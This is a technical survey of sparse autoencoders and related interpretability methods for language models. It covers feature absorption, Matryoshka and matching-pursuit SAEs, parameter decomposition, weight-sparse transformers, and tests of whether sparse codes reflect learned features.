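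If A and B are independent and B is active with weight 1 on 10% of inputs, B's range is −1 to 9. Every cosine satisfies the condition, so the pair can be stable at any angle. If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", B is never active when A is inactive. The range then shrinks to the single value −1, which requires a cosine of 1. The two atoms would have to point in the same direction, so they wouldn't be separate features.

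A dictionary can keep the atoms for "dog" and "labrador" from occurring together in two ways. It can replace "dog" with an atom for each breed, which is splitting, or it can keep "labrador" and narrow "dog" to "any dog except a labrador", which is absorption. Absorption is therefore a kind of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "everything else".

Leaving "labrador" out of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. If the reconstruction error contains a "labrador" direction that occurs only with "dog", an optimal dictionary has to mix some of that direction into its "dog" atom, even if the "labrador" and "dog" directions are perpendicular.

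Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2. About 3,700 atoms were active often enough to test, and none of their 14 million pairs violated the condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, an atom for French loan words in English was active so widely on French text that it became the parent of a grammatical atom. The theory predicts no hierarchies on text like the training data, whatever that data is, so their absence isn't evidence that GPT-2 has no hierarchical features. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, and it doesn't account for the limits of one-step encoders.

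The theory also implies that an optimal dictionary with enough atoms needs at most one atom per activation. If a code uses several atoms to reconstruct an activation, a single atom pointing in the direction of the reconstruction would give the same result with a lower L1, by the triangle inequality. Activations on the same ray from the SAE's learned shift can share an atom, and those very close to the shift need none. Splitting can therefore continue after the dictionary has found all the features, until each atom stands for a direction in which some data point lies.

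### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own. Bussmann and colleagues arranged a dictionary of 65,536 atoms into five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048 atoms and the largest with all of them. The loss for each activation adds up the reconstruction errors of all five groups.

Suppose "starts with S" belongs to the smallest group and "short" does not. On the word "short", the smallest group has a squared error of 1 if "starts with S" is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss, while the lower L1 penalty subtracts only about 0.06 at λ = 0.1. If the two atoms are always in the same group, however, absorption lowers the loss as much as before.

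In a toy test with a tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE absorbed parents into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap. Bussmann and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs. With about 40 active atoms, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
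| Atoms needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training the Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer, but they were clearly better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Their performance usually held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other types often got worse. A slightly larger reconstruction error is to be expected, since absorption helps an SAE meet its sparsity target.

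First letters are a favourable test, though, because they are common and apply to many words, so their atoms are likely to end up in an early group. A rare parent with even rarer children could share a group with them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to losses that treat each activation separately and so don't encourage an SAE to use the same atom for the same concept every time. Adding a penalty for inconsistent choices of atom within a batch reduced both problems without worsening reconstruction.

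### Matching pursuit for hierarchies

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the one-step encoder with matching pursuit and trained the dictionary together with it. They intended the method for a geometry they call conditional orthogonality. In this geometry, concepts at different levels of a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "labrador", have perpendicular directions, but the directions of concepts at the same level, such as two breeds, may overlap.

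Matching pursuit suits features that are sums of other features. After it subtracts the "dog" component from an activation, the residual is perpendicular to "dog" and contains whatever distinguishes this dog from others, so the breed atom only has to match the residual.

One experiment compared four types of SAE on artificial data with 20 concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the similarities between siblings but absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children separate but gave siblings negative cosine similarities that the true concepts didn't have. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the sibling similarities when siblings were no more than moderately similar, but it also failed when they were very similar.

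The matching pursuit SAE also explained more variance in activations from four image models than the other SAEs did with the same number of active atoms. The atoms in its dictionaries overlapped more overall, but the atoms it used together overlapped less. In a model that handles both images and captions, most atoms of ordinary SAEs responded to only one of the two, while many of the matching pursuit SAE's atoms responded to both.

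The best evidence that the method recovers hierarchies comes from the artificial data, where the true concepts are known, but Costa and colleagues built those data to have the geometry their encoder assumes. The better reconstructions on image models are weaker evidence, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with the same kind of encoder could reconstruct best and still recover features poorly. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their SAE is better in general, and they warn that its assumptions may not suit categories without levels.

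### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

These remedies all assume that an activation is the sum of the model's features, so that the right dictionary would list them all. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, argues that this assumption could be false even if every feature has a direction. He imagines a language model with a sparse feature for each of 1,000 animals. The directions for the animals and for 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, all lie in the same 50-dimensional subspace. Each animal direction is a weighted sum of the attribute directions. The attributes aren't sparse, because every animal has a size.

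Different circuits (parts of the network that perform a particular computation) use different directions. One circuit reads the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Another reads "furriness" to work out whether someone with allergies might react. The "size" direction also represents the size of houses and economies.

We can see the problem in two dimensions by letting "size" be (1, 0), "furriness" (0, 1) and "bear" (0.6, 0.8). A text about a bear gives the activation (0.6, 0.8), and each circuit takes the dot product with its own direction:

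| | Size | Furriness | Bear | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the circuits read | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Code with attribute atoms | 0.6 | 0.8 | – | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Code with the animal atom | – | – | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Code with all three, halved | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The values in the first row are all correct, but they add up to twice the activation, so no code can contain all of them and also reconstruct the activation.

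Each dictionary therefore makes some circuit look much more complicated than it is. With 1,000 animal atoms, the elephant circuit has one important input, but the furriness circuit has a small connection to every animal atom. With 50 attribute atoms, the furriness circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit needs 50 inputs. With all 1,050 atoms at half strength, every circuit gets half its reading from the atom for its own feature and the other half from many atoms of the other kind.

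An SAE would learn the animals rather than the attributes, because the animal code has a smaller L1 norm. Representing an elephant takes one animal atom with a weight of 1, for an L1 norm of 1, whereas 50 attribute weights of equal size would have an L1 norm of about 7. If the animals' attribute values follow no special pattern, the smallest linearly dependent set in the combined dictionary has 51 atoms, so codes with up to 25 atoms are unique. This includes the animal code, but that code leaves out the attributes that other circuits use.

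### Does the model have a notion of an elephant?

Several researchers replied that such a model has no separate notion of an elephant. If "elephant" is just the sum of certain attributes, the attributes are the basic units, and "elephant" is a combination of them, like "red triangle". The model couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit if they had exactly the same attributes. A true elephant feature should be able to occur with any attributes, including small, pink and furry.

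Further training raises another version of this objection. Suppose the model learns a new attribute, such as how many points an animal's name scores in Scrabble. New circuits might then read "elephant" as a sum that includes this attribute, while older circuits still read the old one. It would be misleading to say that both sets of circuits use the same feature.

Bushnaq thinks the elephant direction matters even though he accepts that the animals are sums of attributes. Some circuits read that direction, and a description in terms of attributes hides this. Every feature is likewise a combination of the network's neurons, yet describing everything in terms of neurons isn't much help. He says the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the two directions, with interference of around 0.14, since such overlaps are on the order of 1/√50. In the Scrabble example, he thinks a good tool should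 show two related but different directions, and he says the same drift could happen in any model.

A second reply is that a code could mix the two kinds of atom and use whichever description is shortest. An ordinary rabbit would need only "rabbit", and an unusually cute one could be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". These codes are short, but their weights still differ from the values the circuits read. In the two-dimensional example, an unusually large bear might be "bear" plus 0.5 times "size", or (1.1, 0.8). The code's weight on "size" is 0.5, but the size circuit reads 1.1 because "bear" already includes some size.

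To answer the first objection, Bushnaq changed the example so that the animals occupy 100 dimensions. Fifty hold the attributes, and in the other 50 each animal has its own random direction. An elephant and a rabbit with the same attributes would now have different activations, so the model has something like a label for each animal. Bushnaq thinks the original problem remains.

A dictionary with 50 attribute atoms and 1,000 label atoms can reconstruct every activation without counting anything twice, but whether it makes the circuits simple depends on what they read. If the elephant circuit reads only the label, it has a single input, and the attribute circuits are simple too. If it reads the whole elephant direction, it still has connections to all the attributes. A model might use the whole direction because doing so reduces interference. If the attribute and label parts have the same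 length, interference between two animals is typically about 0.10 when a circuit reads the whole direction, compared with about 0.14 when it reads only the label.

The example is hypothetical, and nobody in the exchange showed that a language model stores animals this way. But it refutes the idea that a sum of features follows automatically once each feature has a direction that circuits can read. The objection about basic units doesn't change this, because it only concerns how to build the activations. We would have to look at the circuits to find out which directions they use.

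### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts with the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method looks for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input.

Later versions split each weight matrix into rank-one parts. Each part reads the activation along one direction and writes the result along another, so the directions that the parts read are candidates for the model's features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that can use more parts than the matrix's rank, so the directions they read can be linearly dependent. One part could read "size", another "furriness" and a third "bear". The parts have to add up to the weights, not to the activation, so nothing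 is counted twice.

However, linear dependence makes this sum ambiguous as well. A part that reads "bear" is equivalent to one that reads 0.6 times "size" and 0.8 times "furriness" and writes to the same place, so we could merge it into the other two parts without changing the matrix. To choose between the two versions, the method has to take into account later computation in the network. If a later ReLU zeroes the bear circuit's output unless the reading is high, that part makes no difference on most texts, and it makes sense to keep it separate. Without such a nonlinearity, there may be no reason to prefer three parts to two.

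The preference for few active parts can also be too strong, much as it can in SAEs. In tests on toy models, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) found parts that closely matched the known computations, including the correct number, 50, in one output matrix. But when the penalty on active parts was too strong, the method split that matrix into about one part per input feature. Each part then affected several features, and the reconstruction got worse. The method therefore needs a well-chosen penalty, and on a language model nobody knows the correct number of parts in advance.

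*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the newest version to a small language model, including its attention layers, which have been difficult for SAEs. It also traces how the parts interact on particular prompts. The researchers checked which parts mattered with an adversarial test, which removes supposedly unimportant parts in the way most likely to change the output. They found this test important for identifying the right parts and think it casts doubt on some results from less demanding tests.

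*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an experiment on a 67-million-parameter language model. Retraining only one number, the scaling factor of one part, destroyed the model's ability to predict German text. This is good evidence that the part matters for German, but it doesn't show which direction counts as the "German" feature, or whether other circuits read the same information along different directions. Researchers could test Bushnaq's argument directly by training a small model whose circuits are known to read both animals and attributes, and checking whether the method recovers both.

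## Training the language model itself to have sparser representations

SAEs and parameter decomposition both start with a trained model. The alternative is to change the model so that its neurons or coordinates match features, or so that its feature directions are closer to perpendicular. Researchers have tried this by using a new activation function, keeping most weights at zero, and making an SAE a permanent part of the model. If models benefit from superposition, removing it should make them worse, and some of these experiments roughly indicate how much worse.

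### Softmax linear units

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of Anthropic's transformers. The usual function treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the neurons' inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. A feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread equally over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This favors representations in which each feature has its own neuron.

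Models with this change performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. The team then added a layer norm after the SoLU, a step that subtracts the average of the activations and rescales them to a standard size. With the layer norm, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

But the layer norm also makes superposition possible again. With four neurons, SoLU shrinks (1, −1, 1, −1) to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and the layer norm turns it back into (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models "smuggle" features past the SoLU in this way. In one neuron they examined, which responds to "left" and "right", weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after the layer norm than before it.

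They regard the drop and recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. If they are right, the benefit of superposition is roughly equivalent to 30% to 50% of a model's size. But they originally added the layer norm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, so part of the recovery may be unrelated to superposition.

"Softmax Linear Units" measured interpretability by having evaluators look at texts that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons with such a rule from about 35% to about 60%, but with 64 layers only from 33% to 42%. The researchers later lost confidence in this measure because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active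 and to many others when weakly active, a pattern that SoLU with a layer norm encourages.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, which is a reason to constrain the whole network. The survey also describes attention penalties that train each head to read from only a few tokens. Performance stays close to the original model's, but sparse attention patterns don't by themselves make the activations sparse.

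### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the weights throughout the network, including the token embeddings. They trained models to predict Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They increased the share of zeros during training until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also applied a milder constraint to the activations, keeping about a quarter of them nonzero inside the layers and where the layers read from or write to the residual stream.

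Unlike an ordinary transformer, a weight-sparse model has a privileged basis in its residual stream, because rotating a sparse matrix generally fills in its zeros. A neuron needs about 100 nonzero weights to read a feature spread over 100 coordinates, but only one to read a feature that has its own coordinate. If every feature had its own coordinate, the feature directions would be a basis, and each activation would have exactly one code. Giving every feature its own coordinate takes a much wider model, but a model with sparse weights can be made wider without adding nonzero weights.

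Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and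 make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Part of this gap arises because the training method leaves many neurons dead and the software doesn't take full advantage of the zeros. But sparsity itself also reduces ability, since setting more weights to zero without changing the total number made the predictions worse, though it shrank the circuits. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank the circuits and improved the predictions.

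Gao and colleagues have so far not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Even in their smaller models, some concepts remain spread over several neurons that also do other things. They suggest that a little superposition may always be useful to a model, or that their models need to be as wide as a large SAE dictionary.

### Checking the circuits and the weights

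*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on three English-language tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of them, but the result was weaker on the third. The pruning can, however, produce circuits that don't reflect what the model does. In a nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

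Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those prompts. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method rather than weight-sparse training, and recommends comparing circuit sizes again with a method that extracts more faithful circuits.

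Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual MLP weights without pruning. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only at the places that fit the description undid most of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid little of it.

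| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because their models differ mainly in sparsity. The difference between the rows is large, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on predictions have one.

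### Fine-tuning a model around a sparse autoencoder

An SAE normally describes a model's activations without changing them, and leaves some reconstruction error. If you insert the SAE into the model so that later layers receive only the reconstruction, the activations at that point have exact sparse codes. The model's predictions get worse at first because it was not trained on reconstructions, but further training can reverse much of the decline. Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can reach a low prediction loss when it is fine-tuned with the SAE in place and held fixed.

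Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, also made the atoms more nearly perpendicular. They used Gemma-2-2B and inserted a TopK SAE with 65,536 atoms and k = 20 after the 13th of its 26 layers. The method has two steps:

1. Fine-tune an existing SAE on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The loss is the relative reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the squared dot products between different atoms. To save time, each training step computes this sum for only 1,024 randomly chosen atoms.
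2. Freeze the decoder, insert the SAE, and train the model on the same data. This step uses low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable corrections to existing weights, here those of the attention layers and the SAE's encoder.

They compared λ = 0 (no penalty), 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. To measure coherence, they added up the squared dot products among random sets of 1,024 active atoms. The total fell with each increase in λ.

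The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions can't fall below 0.0205, by a version of the Welch bound for averages, and random directions already have 0.0208. So at best the penalty removes the overlap beyond what random directions would have. The atoms remain linearly dependent, and the model still has superposition. A few near-duplicate atoms also hardly affect the total, although the guarantee of unique codes depends on the closest pair.

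The penalty didn't significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. But Miller and colleagues compared the penalized SAEs with an unpenalized SAE in the same place, so the result doesn't show how inserting an SAE affects accuracy. They also fine-tuned and tested the model only on mathematics. With the strictest penalty, the model used about two thirds as many atoms as without one, which could be a loss of capacity that would hurt performance on more varied text.

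### Changing one atom and leaving the rest alone

Miller and colleagues wanted to change one feature without disturbing others. If later layers read each atom along its own direction, adding an amount δ of one atom changes the reading of every other atom by δ times the cosine between the two. The researchers prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output, and this limit rises with the average squared cosine.

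But with this many atoms, the squared side effects of a change add up to at least 27δ² on average, even if the atoms are arranged perfectly. Each side effect is only about 2% of the change, so later layers might be able to ignore them. Overlapping atoms also don't have to interfere if later layers use separate probe vectors, as in Garg and colleagues' examples. So we can't tell from the theory how much the penalty helps in practice.

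For the main experiment, they found 12 atoms that stand for male first names and chose 30 word problems about a man or boy. Whenever the atom for the name in the problem became active, they set it to zero and added the atom for another name with a weight of 200. Trying every pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model would solve the same problem with the new name.

The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strictest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. The old name almost always disappeared, and the share of correct solutions was about the same for every λ. Two further measures compare the answers before and after the swap:

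| λ | Share of the original text kept | Difference in atoms used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

If the swap changed nothing else, the first number would be high and the second low. The strictest penalty does slightly better than the other settings on both, while the two weaker penalties do worse than no penalty. The confidence intervals for the share of text kept overlap between the strictest penalty and no penalty. The penalty clearly makes it easier to insert a new name, but the evidence that it keeps the other features intact is much weaker.

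Results for other concepts were mixed. When the researchers swapped animals, the model solved 72.5% of the problems with the strictest penalty and 62.8% without one. When they swapped locations, the new location appeared slightly less often with the penalty (56%) than without it (60%). In Llama 3.2 1B, a stricter penalty again made new names appear more often. Miller and colleagues point out that the name in a word problem doesn't affect the answer. Swapping a feature that the calculation depends on would be a harder test.

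In one case, researchers replaced the atom for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums and fish tanks. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still gave the right answer, 624. The later layers evidently combined the atom with a context that called for a person, which a reader could not have predicted from the atom's label alone.

### Whether a sparse model computes like an ordinary one

One objection to this approach is that a model trained to be sparse may solve problems differently from the ordinary models that people want to understand. Gao and colleagues' sparse and ordinary models mostly have trouble predicting the same tokens, and both fail on long nested lists. This is some evidence that they work similarly, although different algorithms can fail on the same inputs.

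To try to connect the two kinds of model directly, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose codes are the sparse model's activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

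The researchers picked both signals by hand, and they had trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one. The tests show that the ordinary model has directions with the expected effects, but it might still compute the signals differently from the sparse model.

Changing the model may also be less necessary because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are already as sparse a set of features as SAE atoms. They used these neurons to trace circuits. This doesn't help with the residual stream, which has no neurons.

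One reply to the objection is that a sparse model is worth studying or using for its own sake. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of sparse models, up to the capability of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. They think training the most capable models this way would cost too much to be feasible. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside of the method, but one the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

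A model fine-tuned around an SAE is more realistic to deploy. The SAE in Miller and colleagues' experiment adds about 300 million weights, a little over a tenth the size of Gemma-2-2B. Since the SAE is part of the model in use, nobody has to show that it matches some other model. But it makes the activations sparse at only one point, and the layers before and after it stay as dense as they were.

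## What sparsity shows about the features a model uses

In Miller and colleagues' fine-tuned model, the later layers receive only a sum of dictionary atoms, so they have to compute with them. In an ordinary model, an SAE only describes the activations from outside. People who call its atoms the model's features infer this from the activations' short codes. They reason that such codes rarely arise by chance, so the model must have built the activations from the atoms and must go on to compute with them. But the activations could be sparse simply because text is sparse, whatever the model has learned. Later layers could also use the activations in ways that the atoms don't reflect.

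### How sparse the activations are

Counting the nonzero weights in a code is a poor measure of sparsity, because many of them can be tiny. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, proposed a measure called the normalized loss:

(‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁) / (λ · largest weight)

They average the numerator and the largest weight over many activations, and set λ to about a tenth of the largest weight. For the code (4, 2, 2) with λ = 0.4 and a perfect reconstruction, the normalized loss is 8/4 = 2, which counts one atom at full strength and two at half strength. A squared error of 0.8 would add 0.5. Leaving atoms out therefore doesn't make a code look sparser if the error grows too much.

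Deng and colleagues checked the measure on artificial activations built from 1,024 random features in 256 dimensions. The strengths of the active features varied between 0 and 1, so 20 active features should give a value of about 10. The measure was close to the right value up to about 20 and then flattened, so you can't infer much about the true number from a higher reading. It clearly separated sparse data from three kinds of data that weren't sums of a few features, including normally distributed vectors. But they warn that sparse data start to look normally distributed when there are far more features than dimensions. Their tests had four or eight features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have more than 20 atoms per dimension.

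They then measured the token embeddings of several small language models, including GPT-2. The normalized loss was always much lower than for normally distributed vectors, and low enough for the measure to be reliable. Many atoms also had recognizable meanings. GPT-2's embedding of "season" had its three largest weights on atoms for television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time. The three largest weights for "physics" were on atoms for physical sciences, fields of study, and astronomy.

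Deng and colleagues compared the sparsity of activations across the layers of four small BERT models. The embedding layer was the sparsest. Sparsity fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones, perhaps because the model first gathers information from the context and then keeps only what is needed for the prediction.

Normally distributed vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because they have no structure beyond their mean and variances. If activations formed 1,000 tight clusters, a dictionary with one atom per cluster would give a normalized loss close to 1, even if nothing in the model resembled a sum of features.

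*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used a different test on larger models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with up to 9 billion parameters. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular features that are either absent or present with strength 1, its squared length is the number of active features, which a linear function of the activation can compute. For normally distributed vectors centered on zero, no linear function predicts the squared length at all. In the language models, a linear function predicted the squared length of activations almost perfectly.

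Engels and colleagues call this reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis, but activations with a nonzero mean can pass the test without having any features. Suppose the activations are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, and their mean is three times as long as the vector of their standard deviations (γ = 3 in Simon and colleagues' measure). A linear function would then predict about 95% of the variance in their squared length.

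### Transformers that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has no learned features, so it makes a good control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. One version was the model before its first training step. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same average and variance, but one of these two kept the trained token embeddings.

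They also needed a case in which the scores should be bad, so they gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token occurred, even when the same word was repeated.

To score an atom's description, they had a language model read texts with some tokens marked and judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for the case with changing embeddings were close to chance. Other measures gave mixed results:

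| Measure | Does it separate trained from random models? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the atoms' descriptions | Somewhat in the smallest models, hardly in the largest |
| Similarity between activation and reconstruction | Often not |
| Loss recovered | Can't be used, since random models predict text badly anyway |
| Range of tokens that activate an atom | Yes, especially in later layers |

The last measure is the entropy of an atom's activity across different tokens. It is zero for an atom active only on "the", and ln 8, or about 2.08, for an atom whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as you'd expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, so most atoms there detect only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy as a direct measure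 of abstraction.

An atom that detects one token is easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores. The gap may have closed in larger models because their SAEs were larger. Heap and colleagues used 64 atoms per dimension, which gives 32,768 atoms for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs had enough atoms to have one for every token.

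Two other results suggest that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' atoms for a random GPT-2 rarely reappeared in other training runs. According to Heap and colleagues, earlier research on chess found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. The chess researchers knew which properties of the board to look for, so they didn't have to rely on automatic descriptions.

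### How the data can make activations sparse

Suppose the input to a layer already has a sparse code, x = Dz + e, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result is

Wx = (WD)z + We.

Multiplying by W changes the atoms from D to WD but leaves the code z the same, so a layer can pass on sparsity without having learned anything. A transformer's text input is already very sparse, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. If you used the token embeddings as the dictionary, every input would have an exact code with one atom.

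A transformer also has nonlinear layers, which the equation doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with a ReLU on either sums of a few features or normally distributed vectors. SAEs could code the sums much more sparsely than the normally distributed vectors. The difference was much smaller in the network's outputs, and even the outputs from normally distributed inputs had fairly sparse codes. Passing word vectors through such a network also made them easier to code sparsely. So a random network may create some sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

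A random transformer's activations encode the current token, so an atom that detects that token describes them accurately. Heap and colleagues say their results don't show that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. But a short code and a good description can both come from the text, so they are weak evidence that an atom represents something the model computes.

### What the codes leave out

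Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of SAEs is surprisingly predictable, whereas it should look like noise if the dictionary listed all of a model's features. Depending on the SAE, a linear function of the activation predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

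A missing feature makes the error predictable in this way. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), and the SAE has an atom for the first coordinate but none for the second. The reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2), which you can get from the activation by keeping only the second coordinate. Weights that are too small would also make the error predictable, because the error would be a fixed fraction of the activation. Reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so small weights explain only part of the result.

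The rest of the error, which no linear function of the activation predicts, is a bigger problem for the idea that larger dictionaries will eventually find everything. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, enlarging the dictionary barely changed the size of this error when the number of active atoms was fixed at around 60. In other layers it shrank a little. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, which left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part and 54% in the linearly predictable part. The atoms learned from the unpredictable part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

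When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a poor encoder was causing such errors by keeping the dictionaries and computing better codes with a greedy search. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the unpredictable part hardly changed. They suspect that some of the unpredictable part consists of nonlinear functions of features, which SAEs may never learn. The evidence for this is indirect, since the unpredictable part also depends on the SAE's output.

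### Features that need more than one direction

Some of the missing structure may be features that don't fit on a line. In a separate 2024 paper, Engels and other colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another.

If a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a unit circle, an SAE can give each day its own atom, so that every code has one active atom and an L1 norm of 1. It can also use four atoms, one in each direction along the circle's two axes, but then most days need two active atoms and the average L1 norm is about 1.27. Sparsity therefore favours the seven separate atoms. They reconstruct the days perfectly, but the codes don't show that Monday and Tuesday are neighbours. You can only recover the circle by comparing the atoms, since those for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity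 of 0.62. The seven atoms are linearly dependent, with a spark of 3, because they all lie in one plane.

A block-sparse featurizer handles this by activating small groups of atoms, called blocks, instead of single atoms. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions, which borrow an idea from older research on structured sparsity. Two of them keep the k blocks with the longest weight vectors and set the others to zero. Within an active block, all the weights can be nonzero, and any of them can be negative. The days of the week would need one block of two atoms. If Monday has the weights (1, 0), Tuesday has (0.62, 0.78).

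Grouping atoms into blocks also shortens the description of a code. Specifying which 40 atoms are active in a dictionary of 16,384 takes about 401 bits. If the atoms come in blocks of four and ten blocks are active, it takes about 98 bits. Fel and colleagues compared the total description length for activations from the image model DINOv3, including the weights, the remaining error and the dictionary. Blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those of an ordinary SAE.

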